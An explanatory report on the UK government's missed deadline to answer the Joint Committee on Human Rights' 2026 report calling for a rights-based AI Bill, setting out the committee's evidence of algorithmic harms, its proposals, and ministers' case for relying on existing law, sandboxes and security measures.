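# The UK government's response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights report on AI

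## The report, the deadline and the missing reply

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, told the government that existing law does not protect people from harm by artificial intelligence (AI). The committee, which is made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, published the report on 14 September 2026. It made 20 recommendations, and the main one was a dedicated AI law, the AI Bill. The government had two months to publish a formal reply to the recommendations, which made the reply due on Saturday 14 November 2026. No reply had been found by 6 December.

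On 17 November, three days after the deadline, representatives of ten organisations wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to complain that the government had not responded and to ask for an AI law based on human rights. The campaign group Open Rights Group republished the letter unchanged on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), so its statement that ministers had issued no response applies to 17 November, not 1 December. Privacy International, a charity that signed the letter and had given evidence to the committee, says on an undated web page, *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, that the deadline passed "with no commitments". The latest public letter to the committee from Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, is not a response to the report, as it dates from 1 April, more than five months before the report came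 out. Parliament's website lists it as *Correspondence from Kanishka Naranyan MP* (2026), misspelling his name.

### The committee and its inquiry

Select committees are small groups of parliamentarians who examine what the government does, take evidence and publish reports. Most belong to either the House of Commons or the House of Lords, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights has up to six members from each. It considers human rights in the United Kingdom, but not individual cases. Much of its work is checking how bills, which are proposed laws, would affect rights. It also runs longer inquiries on themes it chooses.

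Six of the twelve members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights are Labour, three are Conservative, two are Liberal Democrat and one is a crossbench peer, who sits with no party, according to the membership list printed with the report. The chair, Alex Sobel, is a Labour MP. Because the governing party has the chair and half the seats, ministers cannot easily dismiss the committee's demand for a new law as opposition politics.

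The inquiry began in July 2025 with a fairly narrow question: whether existing law and regulation were enough to protect human rights in the UK as AI spread. The committee took written evidence until 5 September 2025 and received more than 70 submissions. It also held ten public hearings. According to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the web page for the inquiry, the witnesses in early 2026 included:

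- Google, Meta and Microsoft;
- smaller AI firms and researchers;
- the media regulator Ofcom, the data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

Narayan, then a junior minister, appeared last, on 25 February 2026. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), records thirteen numbered questions from members.

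### What the committee published

The report has 233 paragraphs and ends with 59 numbered findings, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Of these, 39 are conclusions, in which the committee gives its judgement on the evidence, and 20 are recommendations, in which it asks the government to act. A formal reply has to address the recommendations above all. Ten members were present when the committee agreed the text on 9 September.

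The report's five chapters cover what AI is, the rights at stake, the current law, its failings and the proposed remedies. The report focuses mainly on three rights: to equal treatment without discrimination, to privacy (including the protection of personal data), and to an effective remedy, which means having a wrong corrected. The committee broadly divides AI systems into those that do one specific task, such as filtering spam, and generative systems, which are built on a large general-purpose model that many products can share.

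Because AI models are shared, several companies may have worked on a system before it affects anyone, and the report's terms reflect this. A developer is a company that designs or trains an AI model or system. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system on or for people, such as an employer, a council or a police force. The AI lifecycle runs from design and training, through testing and release, to use and monitoring. When a council buys software to flag suspicious benefit claims, the council is the deployer and the firm that built the software is the developer. A fault that harms a claimant may result from a training decision the council never saw. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that UK law applies mainly at the point of use and so leaves responsibility with the deployer.

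The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It has no statutory powers and tests models by voluntary agreement with their developers.

### Two months, and no penalty

The two-month rule is a convention. The Cabinet Office's guidance for civil servants, *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), which officials call the Osmotherly Rules, sets it out most fully. Under it, departments "should aim" to answer a select committee within two months of publication. The same applies to joint committees unless the committee agrees to a longer timetable. The October 2014 text is still listed as the latest version on the government's web page for the guidance, *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010).

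Parliament has never endorsed these rules, as the journalist Richard Vize noted in the magazine Civil Service World. They are the government's own account of how it should behave. According to its procedural notes, Parliament also expects a reply within two months, but no statute sets this deadline.

Under the guidance, if a reply will be late, a minister should write to the chair, or an official to the committee's clerk, with the reasons and a likely date. The department can send an interim reply and follow it with a fuller one. It should take more than six months only in exceptional circumstances. For this report, the six months end on 14 March 2027. No letter explaining the delay had surfaced by 6 December, but an official's note to the clerk or an extension agreed in private would leave no public trace.

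Very little happens if a department fails to reply. On 16 June 2026 an MP speaking for the Women and Equalities Committee told the Commons that the health department was two months late with a reply on harmful cosmetic procedures. *Point of Order* (2026), in Hansard, the official record of debates, gives the Deputy Speaker's answer. She called the two-month deadline a "long-standing and well-understood convention" and said the department should explain itself to the committee, but added that she had no power to compel a response. She referred the MP to the Table Office, whose staff help members submit parliamentary questions.

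Late replies are common. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, said in March 2026 that since September 2024 the government had missed the recommended response time for 29 reports from Lords committees (Parallel Parliament, *House of Lords*, 2026). That count leaves out the Joint Committee on Human Rights, on the ground that replies to its reports usually follow the timetable of particular bills rather than the two-month period. This reasoning fits the committee's work on bills but not a free-standing inquiry like this one, for which the report's title page gave the government two months.

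Some departments have been far more than three weeks late. In 2023 the committee that scrutinised the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities (DLUHC) complained that the department had answered none of its seven reports that session on time, according to Civil Service World's *'Repeat offender' DLUHC rapped for slow responses to committee reports*. Local Government Lawyer reported that the average delay was six months and that one reply arrived 20 months after publication. A year earlier the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, complained in a letter on the UK Parliament website that a reply on immigration and Scotland was "some four years overdue".

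Given that record, three weeks of silence is weak evidence of anything. The signatories of the November letter feared that it might reflect a habit of overlooking human rights in AI policy. It may, but departments are also late with replies on housing and cosmetic surgery, and a late reply can still accept much of what a committee recommends. Ministers' statements about AI law are a better guide to their intentions than the delay.

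A committee waiting for an overdue reply can publish a letter demanding a date, as the Environmental Audit Committee did in February 2026 when the housing department was about six weeks late. That letter asked for confirmation of a date by 5 March, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State for Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2026), which wrongly calls the reply deadline "statutory". Members can also table questions or raise the matter in the chamber. The committee can ask the minister to return to give evidence, or issue a special report on the delay, as the levelling-up committee did in 2023. These measures all work by embarrassing the government. Committees do have formal powers to call for papers and witnesses, but according to the Osmotherly Rules, only the House as a whole can enforce them.

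### What a reply would look like, and what it would be worth

The government usually replies on matters of substance with a command paper, a document that ministers present to Parliament. On lesser matters, a minister may send the committee a letter or memorandum, which the committee can publish, often as a special report. A minister may also reply in a statement to the House. Whatever the form, the government normally goes through the recommendations in turn and accepts each one, accepts it in part, rejects it or "notes" it, which means acknowledging it without promising anything.

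Even a plain acceptance is only a statement of policy and does not bind the government to legislate. Ministers still have to draft a bill, find time for it and get it through both Houses, and they can change their minds at any stage. For example, in January 2025 the government responded to an earlier report on AI governance by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which published the response as its *1st Special Report* (2025). The government agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Rijo reported that no dedicated AI Bill had appeared as of October 2026.

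Under the Cabinet Office guidance, ministers should avoid seeming to anticipate a reply while it is outstanding. They may correct errors, answer criticism and restate existing policy. They may also accept or reject a recommendation at once where the government's position is already "established and clear". Speeches and parliamentary answers since September can therefore show current policy, but a minister who restates it has not necessarily considered the committee's argument against it.

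### Who answers for AI

The government that owes the reply has changed its leader and its departments since it gave evidence. Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, as the inquiry was ending, and quickly abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run AI policy. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, shows where DSIT's work went. Most of the science and innovation brief joined an enlarged business department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. According to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, Jonathan Reynolds leads the business department and the post of technology secretary no longer exists.

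Narayan, a former junior minister, has been Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence since 20 July 2026. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member. His post is shared between the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to his government profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. PCR's *Narayan appointed UK's first Minister for AI* (2026) reported that a separate AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, supports the prime minister.

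| Department | Work that bears on the committee's report |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, AISI, the AI Taskforce, AI in the public sector |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AI policy, data infrastructure, the use of AI across the economy |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Online safety, oversight of Ofcom, the Government Digital Service |
| Housing, Communities and Local Government | The Office for Equality and Opportunity |

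Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, called AI policy the most fragmented part of the new arrangement and doubted how much of it the AI minister would oversee day to day. The official profile partly resolves this, at least formally, by listing both AI policy and AISI in Narayan's portfolio. The portfolio does not include Ofcom or equality policy, although the committee's recommendations concern both.

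This could affect the timing. Under the Cabinet Office guidance, a reply that covers other departments' responsibilities, contains new policy or is likely to cause political controversy will probably need collective agreement among ministers. A full answer to this report could do all three. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball in July that he expected to get nothing done until the autumn, while officials found out who they now worked for. The committee's report came out in the middle of that period. Reorganisation is a plausible reason for a delay of a few weeks, but this is only a guess, and it is weakened by the fact that the minister who now holds the AI brief also answered the committee's questions in February.

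## The committee's case for a new AI law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that the AI Bill is needed because AI is already harming people in Britain and existing law cannot reliably prevent or remedy the harm. It accepted that AI can benefit human rights as well as the economy, and it credited the government with reducing some risks, especially to national security.

The committee justified a law specifically for AI by describing how AI differs from older technology. It pointed out that AI systems are opaque, so it is often unclear why a system produced a given result, and that people often do not know a system has affected them. It added that AI is used at such scale and speed that a faulty system can harm a huge number of people very quickly.

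Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP on the committee, questioned this reasoning at its hearing on 17 December 2025. He said economists have always used statistics about groups to predict behaviour, and asked what was new apart from faster machines. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, replied that AI gives generalisations about groups a "veneer of neutrality", and that under public law a decision about a person must rest on that person's own circumstances. That requirement is a good reason to restrict how officials use predictions, but it applies to a crude scoring formula as much as to advanced AI.

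### Three rights and the evidence of harm

The committee's summary mentions several harms to equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy in a single sentence, and the public hearings add detail. Many of the examples came from a panel of four witnesses on 29 October 2025, all from campaigning organisations. The transcripts are uncorrected, meaning witnesses had not yet had the chance to fix mistakes.

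On equality, the committee wrote in its summary that it had heard about AI profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. It named no tool there and gave no figures. In October, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the committee about a similar tool. Durham Constabulary had built the harm assessment risk tool (HART) to score how likely a suspect was to reoffend. Officers used the score when deciding whether to prosecute someone or offer a rehabilitation programme. Big Brother Watch found that the software gave significant weight to a suspect's postcode.

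A postcode looks neutral but can act as a proxy for class or ethnicity. Areas with more policing generate more police records, and software trained on those records marks the same areas as risky, according to tèmítópé lasade-anderson, who runs Glitch, a charity that campaigns against discrimination towards Black women in technology. The Durham case shows how discrimination could enter a decision to prosecute, but not how much occurred, because Carlo gave no comparison of outcomes by ethnic group and the investigation was already a few years old.

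In December, Lefley said that evidence released by the Home Office two weeks earlier showed police facial recognition software to be 100 times more inaccurate for Black women than for white women. Police had used this retrospective software, which compares a stored image with a database after the event, for more than a year. Because the evidence came from the government, ministers can hardly dismiss it as a campaigners' estimate. But Lefley gave only the ratio, not the two error rates, which could both be very small. She also could not say whom police had used the software on.

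The committee's main privacy example is live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a list of wanted people. Carlo estimated from police figures that police had scanned about 3 million faces by late October 2025. Fewer than 0.1% of the scans led to an identification and an arrest, which means fewer than 3,000 arrests. This percentage shows how many people police scan for each arrest, but it is a poor measure of accuracy, because hardly anyone who walks past a police camera is wanted and even a perfect system would produce few arrests.

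The evidence on accuracy is more disputed. Carlo recalled an early deployment at Notting Hill Carnival in which 99 of about 100 alerts picked out the wrong person, but conceded that the Metropolitan Police's software had become much more accurate. A report by the force and the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, found no statistically significant discrimination against people of colour when the software ran at a certain setting. Carlo objected, fairly, that the trial was very small, and a small trial can miss a real difference. She also warned that even a low error rate would affect tens of thousands of people if police used the software constantly across the country.

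Lord Sewell of Sanderstead, a Conservative member, asked the campaigners why they did not argue for more AI. He said police already profile people when looking for knife crime suspects, and accurate software might find the right person more reliably than an officer's instinct. Carlo answered that accuracy was not the central issue. She compared live facial recognition to an officer fingerprinting everyone who passed through Westminster station and promising to throw the prints away. Lord Sewell's point is a serious reply to the complaint about discrimination, but it does not address the privacy complaint about identifying people whom police have no reason to suspect.

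The clearest example in the hearings of the need for effective remedy concerns a score that helped decide who was offered a liver transplant. Carlo, drawing on a Financial Times article, described a young woman named Sarah Meredith who was not being offered a transplant. Through their own research, she and her family discovered that the score existed and that her age counted so heavily against her that changing other data would have made no difference. According to Carlo, no human oversaw the score and there was no appeals process. This is one patient's story, told second-hand, but it shows how Meredith had to find out about the system before she could challenge it.

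The committee also wrote that employers use AI to flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. In October, Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International told members that companies in the gig economy, where people work job by job, use algorithms to rate workers, set their pay and decide whether to give them work. Her evidence supports the committee's concern about unexplained decisions at work more than it supports the claim about discipline.

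Some of the other examples are weaker. Carlo said that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit reviews, then said that a significant proportion of the flags were wrong. The second claim implies fewer mistakes if 200,000 was the total number flagged. She also cited the formula that gave about 40% of A-level students lower grades than they expected, while acknowledging that some of her examples were automated decisions rather than AI. These examples are evidence that automation can treat people unfairly, but not that the unfairness is specific to AI.

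### Why the committee thinks existing law fails

The UK has many laws that could apply to AI. lasade-anderson listed the Equality Act, the Human Rights Act, data protection law and the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality. She complained that these laws were not designed with AI in mind, and that they depend on individuals, charities or under-resourced regulators to act after the harm has occurred. Lord Alton of Liverpool, who chaired the hearing, summed this up as "laws by accident".

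The committee's first concern is that existing law applies mainly once an AI system is in use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in its press notice that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. AISI does test models, but only those that developers choose to submit.

Policing shows what can happen without such checks. Lefley told the committee that the 43 territorial police forces can each deploy AI differently, with different basic standards of accuracy. No central body tests the software on police data, and forces often rely on the seller's claims about its reliability. Forces also write their own policies on what counts as lawful use of live facial recognition.

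If nobody checks a system in advance, the law depends on people complaining afterwards, and many people have no way of knowing they have grounds to complain. UK data protection law gives people a right to information about automated decision-making, in which a computer makes a decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. Lefley pointed out that no equivalent right exists when a human makes the decision with input from AI. Police, for example, have no duty to tell an arrested person that facial recognition contributed to the case. Louise Hooper, a barrister who advises governments on AI, added that the protection depends on the type of data in a system and does not cover proxy data.

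People who do find out still have to show what went wrong. Even the organisation using the system may not understand how it reaches its decisions. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK explained that a proxy can hide the real reason for a decision, because the software may act on some other fact that tracks a person's age or ethnicity. Janis Wong, a policy adviser at the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, said that a system may appear fair in each individual case but still be biased across a group, in a pattern that a single claimant cannot see.

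Even when a claim succeeds, the wrong organisation may be held liable. The committee objected that large developers are free to pass liability on to deployers, which often have less money and are less able to spot or prevent a fault. Hooper said that some US insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude widespread AI-related liabilities because they could not estimate the risk. If so, companies may be passing an uninsurable risk on to their customers, and taxpayers would pay where the customer is a public body.

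Lefley used an analogy with knife law to answer the worry that responsibility for AI is too hard to divide. The law bans the manufacture of some knives, restricts who may buy others, and punishes people who carry or use them unlawfully, so each person from maker to user has a separate duty. The analogy works well for software with one purpose, such as matching faces, but less well for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot foresee everything that customers will do with them. To address this, the committee proposes grading duties by each company's role.

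Going to court is the last resort. Judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, is slow and expensive and does not apply to private companies. Lefley said that police use of facial recognition, though widespread, had led to only one case. Carlo said that small charities feared becoming "the regulators of last resort", and Big Brother Watch was backing another challenge at the time.

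Each weakness in this chain makes the next one worse, so the committee wants more than amendments to a few existing Acts. Better rights to compensation would help little if people did not know that AI was involved or could not prove what caused the harm. The developer could correct the fault for every customer at once, but has less reason to do so if others bear the consequences. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*, witnesses also warned the inquiry that the government's approach would fail to deal with harms that spread at scale.

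Sexual deepfakes, fake images of real people that AI tools can produce, complicate the claim that there is a gap in the law. lasade-anderson acknowledged that the Online Safety Act already makes it a crime to share them, but objected that victims lack an affordable way to get redress. Ministers had rejected a proposal for a quick, inexpensive civil process, saying the Act already provided for this. The dispute is over whether existing remedies work, and a new offence would not settle it.

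At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it. Three national regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they needed more funding and closer cooperation, and that statutory powers alone could not deal with the harms, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Their evidence supports the committee's view that regulation is weak and scattered, but it also means that an Act without funding might change little.

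### What the AI Bill would contain

The committee wants the AI Bill to sort AI systems and models by risk. The lowest-risk systems, such as those for shopping, planning social events and simple administration, would face fewer and lighter requirements. Systems that pose a high risk of harming human rights would face heavier duties and need a regulator's permission before anyone could supply or use them. The law would ban the riskiest uses outright.

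According to Rijo, the committee prefers to put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to codes of practice, which a regulator can revise faster than Parliament can pass another law. Lefley recommended this structure for policing, citing the Police and Criminal Evidence Act as a precedent. That Act sets the main principles for police conduct, while codes of practice give the detailed rules for matters such as interviews. She also recognised that this approach is less democratic, since MPs have less say over decisions moved out of primary legislation, and suggested a permanent citizens' panel or assembly as a remedy.

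Hooper wanted new legislation but not risk tiers. She argued that a risk-based law is reactive, because legislators list the uses they know to be dangerous, then wait for the next technology to cause harm before they add it. She thought that starting from people's rights might work better. The committee's design partly meets her objection, because it would ban uses that are incompatible with human rights and apply general principles to the rest. But someone would still have to place each new system in a tier, and a mistake could leave a dangerous system with light duties.

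The definition of AI would matter just as much. Wong warned that a very broad definition could cover traditional, low-risk software, while an overly technical one could make the rules less effective. The committee's own evidence makes this hard to resolve, because a law covering only advanced machine learning might miss the simpler scoring systems behind some of the harms that witnesses described.

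The committee's proposal is much broader than the law that ministers once promised. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, they proposed requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness noted that the government had described the scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a law would probably not cover a benefits algorithm or a police force's facial recognition software, so ministers could keep their promise without addressing most of the committee's concerns.

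The table lists the committee's demands by subject. The press notice does not number them, so the rows do not exactly match the 20 recommendations. The rows on codes of practice, very powerful AI and the Framework Convention (the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights) are based on Rijo's account of the full text.

| Subject | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| New law | A dedicated AI Bill |
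| Framework Convention | A Bill that gives the treaty full effect |
| Risk tiers | Heavier duties for higher-risk systems and models |
| Codes of practice | Broad principles in the Act, with detail in codes |
| Supply chain | Duties at every stage of the AI lifecycle |
| Banned uses | A ban on uses incompatible with human rights |
| Very powerful AI | A ban on systems that risk widespread and very serious harm |
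| Consultation | A public consultation on the exact list of bans |
| Prior approval | A regulator's permission before supply or use of high-risk systems |
| Due diligence | Duties to prevent harm, graded by role and gravity of risk |
| Transparency | Mandatory requirements across the AI lifecycle |
| Notice to people affected | A statement of when and how an organisation uses AI |
| Automated decision-making | Clearer legal safeguards |
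| Human involvement | Stronger data protection rules, under which a token human check is not enough |
| Regulator | One independent statutory body |
| Regulator's powers | Power to set codes and transparency rules and to punish breaches |
| Complaints and monitoring | A central contact point and oversight of AI harms |
| International work | A continued leading role in AI summits and agreements |
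| AISI | Wording not in the press notice; the report discusses AISI among its remedies |

### The committee's answer on growth

The Joint Committee on Human Rights expected ministers to object that regulation would slow economic growth, and its report has a section on whether regulation stifles or supports innovation. The committee argued for a proportionate law that would place most of the burden on dangerous uses and should not burden businesses without justification. It concluded that none of its proposals need stop AI from contributing to growth where this can be done safely.

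The committee also quoted a witness, Lefley, who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." She was criticising the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's January 2025 strategy for expanding the use of AI, in which the phrase "human rights" does not appear. Her remark about priorities gives ministers a reason to accept some economic cost, but does not indicate how large that cost might be.

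Wong argued on more economic grounds that regulation is not necessarily a barrier to innovation, because it provides legal certainty and can to some extent help organisations adopt technology early. The committee's analysis of liability supports her argument. A business that buys AI may currently take on risks it cannot assess, and clearer duties for developers could make it more willing to buy.

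But Wong also warned that too much regulation could inhibit innovation and leave the UK dependent on technology made elsewhere. Large developers are concerned about rules that vary between countries. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, technology companies told the committee that they would welcome more harmonised standards worldwide, which is not the same as asking for a separate British law.

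Ministers could make a more concrete objection based on Europe's experience. The EU AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets graded duties for others, broadly resembles the committee's scheme. Wong reported that organisations trying to comply with the Act had complained of uncertainty and a lack of standards and guidance. A British law that left most of its detail to codes of practice could create the same problem, because companies would know they had duties but not how to meet them until a regulator published the codes.

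## The government's case for relying on existing law

The government says Britain already regulates AI, because its laws on discrimination, data protection, employment and online safety apply whatever technology an organisation uses. Ministers would rather close gaps in those laws as they find them than pass a single Act for AI. They also argue that flexible rules help the economy, and since September 2026 they have talked mostly about security. When Labour took office in 2024, it planned instead to legislate for the most powerful models.

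### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Jones (2026) in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. Once in government, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of those models (*The King's Speech 2024*, 2024). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, sounded more definite. The news site Verdict reported that he planned a "statutory code" requiring companies to share safety test data with the government. On 26 July 2024 he said the government remained committed to AI legislation, a statement that PoliticsHome's opinion article *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025) later used to criticise the government.

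The government made its firmest commitment on 10 January 2025, in its reply to MPs, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). SCL reported that the government agreed AI needed its own legislation and promised a consultation. It also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, which would have given the body a basis in an Act of Parliament.

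Three days later the government set out its plans for spreading the use of AI in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In his foreword, Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". Ministers evidently saw no contradiction between the two documents. A law covering a handful of developers would not have applied to most businesses that use AI, so at that point the pursuit of growth was not a reason to avoid legislating.

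Later in 2025 the government reportedly put the bill off for at least a year. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, relayed a Guardian report that ministers wanted a broader bill covering copyright as well as safety. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September. According to Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, Kendall promised its members appropriate legislation to address any gaps in AI regulation. Her promise was weaker than Labour's original pledge, because it depended on the government finding a gap.

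By spring 2026 the government had published neither a bill nor a consultation, as Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King's Speech* complained. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and none was an AI bill. Jones observed that ministers had instead spread digital policy across many bills on subjects such as police reform, facial recognition, health data and cyber security.

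### Regulating one harm at a time

Narayan gave the fullest defence of this approach when he answered the Joint Committee's questions on 25 February 2026. He said the government regulates better when it can name the specific harm it is worried about. According to the transcript, he told members that liability under existing law was the same whether a system used AI or linear regression, a much older statistical method of predicting from data.

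A person who loses a benefit because of a biased formula suffers the same harm whether or not the formula counts as AI, and some of the campaigners' examples involved simple formulas. Under a general law, a court can decide who is liable without first deciding what AI is. An AI Bill would have to define AI, and some companies would try to design or describe their products to fall outside the definition. Existing law also leaves each kind of harm with the regulator that knows it best. Narayan hoped that the data protection regulator would look for threats to privacy, and the equality regulator for discrimination, whether or not AI was involved.

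His main example of the method was chatbots. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites, but ministers found that some AI chatbots might fall outside it. They used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament, to seek a power to bring those chatbots within the Act. The bill had become law, with provisions on AI, by the time Osborne Clarke published its update on 27 May.

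Ministers can evidently act fast once they notice a problem, so their approach depends on how well they look for problems. Narayan was much less convincing about this. Onwurah, a guest at the hearing, asked him whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor requested in 2023. He said he had not seen any single review of that kind, but pointed to regular reviews of each set of rules and to his own contact with the public and civil society groups. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had checked their rules for gaps, and he accepted that his confidence did not extend to other departments' sectors. The government has promised to fill gaps, but without a list of them it cannot know how much legislation it needs.

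Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative member, said that only a challenge from campaigning organisations had alerted the government to discriminatory results from an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to look for possible benefit fraud. Narayan could not remember whether the algorithm was AI or linear regression, which on his own argument should make no difference. He concluded that departments must properly enforce the standards and contracts they already have. But the public sector equality duty had applied to DWP throughout and had not prevented the problem.

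Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member, also pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds public authorities, so it may not help someone whom a private company harms with AI. Narayan answered that private bodies are subject to equality law, particularly as employers. This is a good answer on discrimination at work, but equality law does not cover every right in the Human Rights Act.

She then asked which regulators could stop an organisation from deploying a dangerous system. Narayan named one legal barrier, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decision-making. He said that regulators check compliance after release for most other harms. Baroness Chakrabarti compared this unfavourably with medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet, because it has so many uses. The internet comparison suits general-purpose models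 but is less persuasive for software with a single job, such as scoring benefit claims.

He said AISI partly made up for the lack of checks before release by helping developers reduce risks early, while regulators enforced the law afterwards. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position". But AISI concentrates on large developers' models and may never examine the software that a council or police force buys.

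Narayan listed several remedies for people harmed by AI. They can sue for breach of contract or in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence. They can also complain to the data protection regulator, report harmful content online or use employment law. Lord Murray asked whether these routes could cope with harm on a massive scale. Narayan said he worried that offenders would automate faster than the authorities could respond. He cited a new fund to help regulators build AI expertise and said he had seen Ofcom hire many more machine learning engineers. He conceded that some routes worked much better than others. This is close to what the regulators told the committee, and it means the government's case depends on money as well as on the content of the law.

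Narayan could describe only part of the system because responsibility for AI was spread across departments. Each department was responsible for its own use of AI, and the Government Digital Service, which another minister oversaw, wrote common standards for all of them. When Onwurah asked what powers the service had to enforce those standards, Narayan did not know and offered to write to her. The approach is attractive because it draws on expertise in each sector, but this also makes it hard for any one minister to say whether it is working.

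### Flexible rules and growth

Narayan told the committee that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that he was more interested in where innovation and safety overlap than in trade-offs between them. He objected to "static forms of regulation", which he thought might suit AI badly because the technology changes so much.

The government had already applied this thinking to automated decision-making. The 2025 Act removed most of the limits on where organisations can use it, except with the most sensitive personal data. It kept people's rights to know about such a decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Narayan said ministers did not want Parliament to prescribe where a new technology could be used, and denied that the change took away anyone's rights. When Lord Murray asked how anybody monitored the remaining safeguards in practice, Narayan said he would have to write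 to the committee. Removing the limits matters more than he suggested if people cannot easily use those rights.

The King's Speech of May 2026 took the idea further. The Prime Minister's Office's briefing notes, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), describe a Regulating for Growth Bill that would strengthen certain regulators' duty to consider economic growth and create powers for sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules. Ministers could modify or suspend existing laws for a trial and quickly make the changes permanent if it succeeded. The government wants to explore AI sandboxes that cover several sectors at once.

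The best argument in the notes is that a rule harms patients if it is unsuitable and keeps a good diagnostic tool out of hospitals. Over the past year, patients waited more than four weeks for the results of nearly 750,000 scans, and the number of radiologists is growing more slowly than demand. Research suggests that AI could help. A law designed to prevent harm should take account of the harm caused by delaying such tools.

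The economic evidence is weaker. The Prime Minister's Office estimated that AI contributed £11.8 billion to the UK economy in 2025, which shows that the industry matters but not that an AI Bill would shrink it. It also reported that nearly a third of UK AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. That figure does not separate the two causes, and a single AI law might be simpler for a start-up than rules from many regulators.

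Ministers say that the bill is not deregulation and that trials would protect consumers, workers and human rights. In February Narayan told the Joint Committee that the government had just consulted on which rules a sandbox must never relax, and that his main concerns were human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property. He had not finished designing the scheme, so he could not yet say what the limits would be.

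A sandbox could exist alongside the committee's AI Bill, with strict rules for dangerous systems and supervised trials for the rest. The two sides disagree more about who should bear the burden of proof. The committee wants companies to show that a high-risk system is safe before release, while the government wants regulators to explain why an old rule should block a new product.

### The turn to security

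In February, Narayan had just returned from an AI summit in India and was pleased that governments were now discussing harms people experience today, such as child abuse and violence against women. He described the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as "a very insular, elite conversation" about long-term risks. He also told Onwurah that AI was not "some radically new magical thing". By the autumn, ministers were instead stressing the dangers of the most advanced models.

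The first sign of the government's position came in a letter of 23 September from Narayan (2026) to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Byrne had written to him on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before. He enclosed an article he had published in the Times, which he said set out the government's approach. He described the safety and security of the British people as the "overriding priority" and said ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This commits the government to nothing, but it does not rule out a law. He did not mention the Joint Committee's report, which had been published nine days earlier.

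Days later, a journalist asked Narayan about a warning from a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He replied that the risks had grown and that he did not think testing models was enough, according to Stan (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports his advice to other countries. Such defences reduce the damage that AI can do, whoever built it, but place no duty on the developer.

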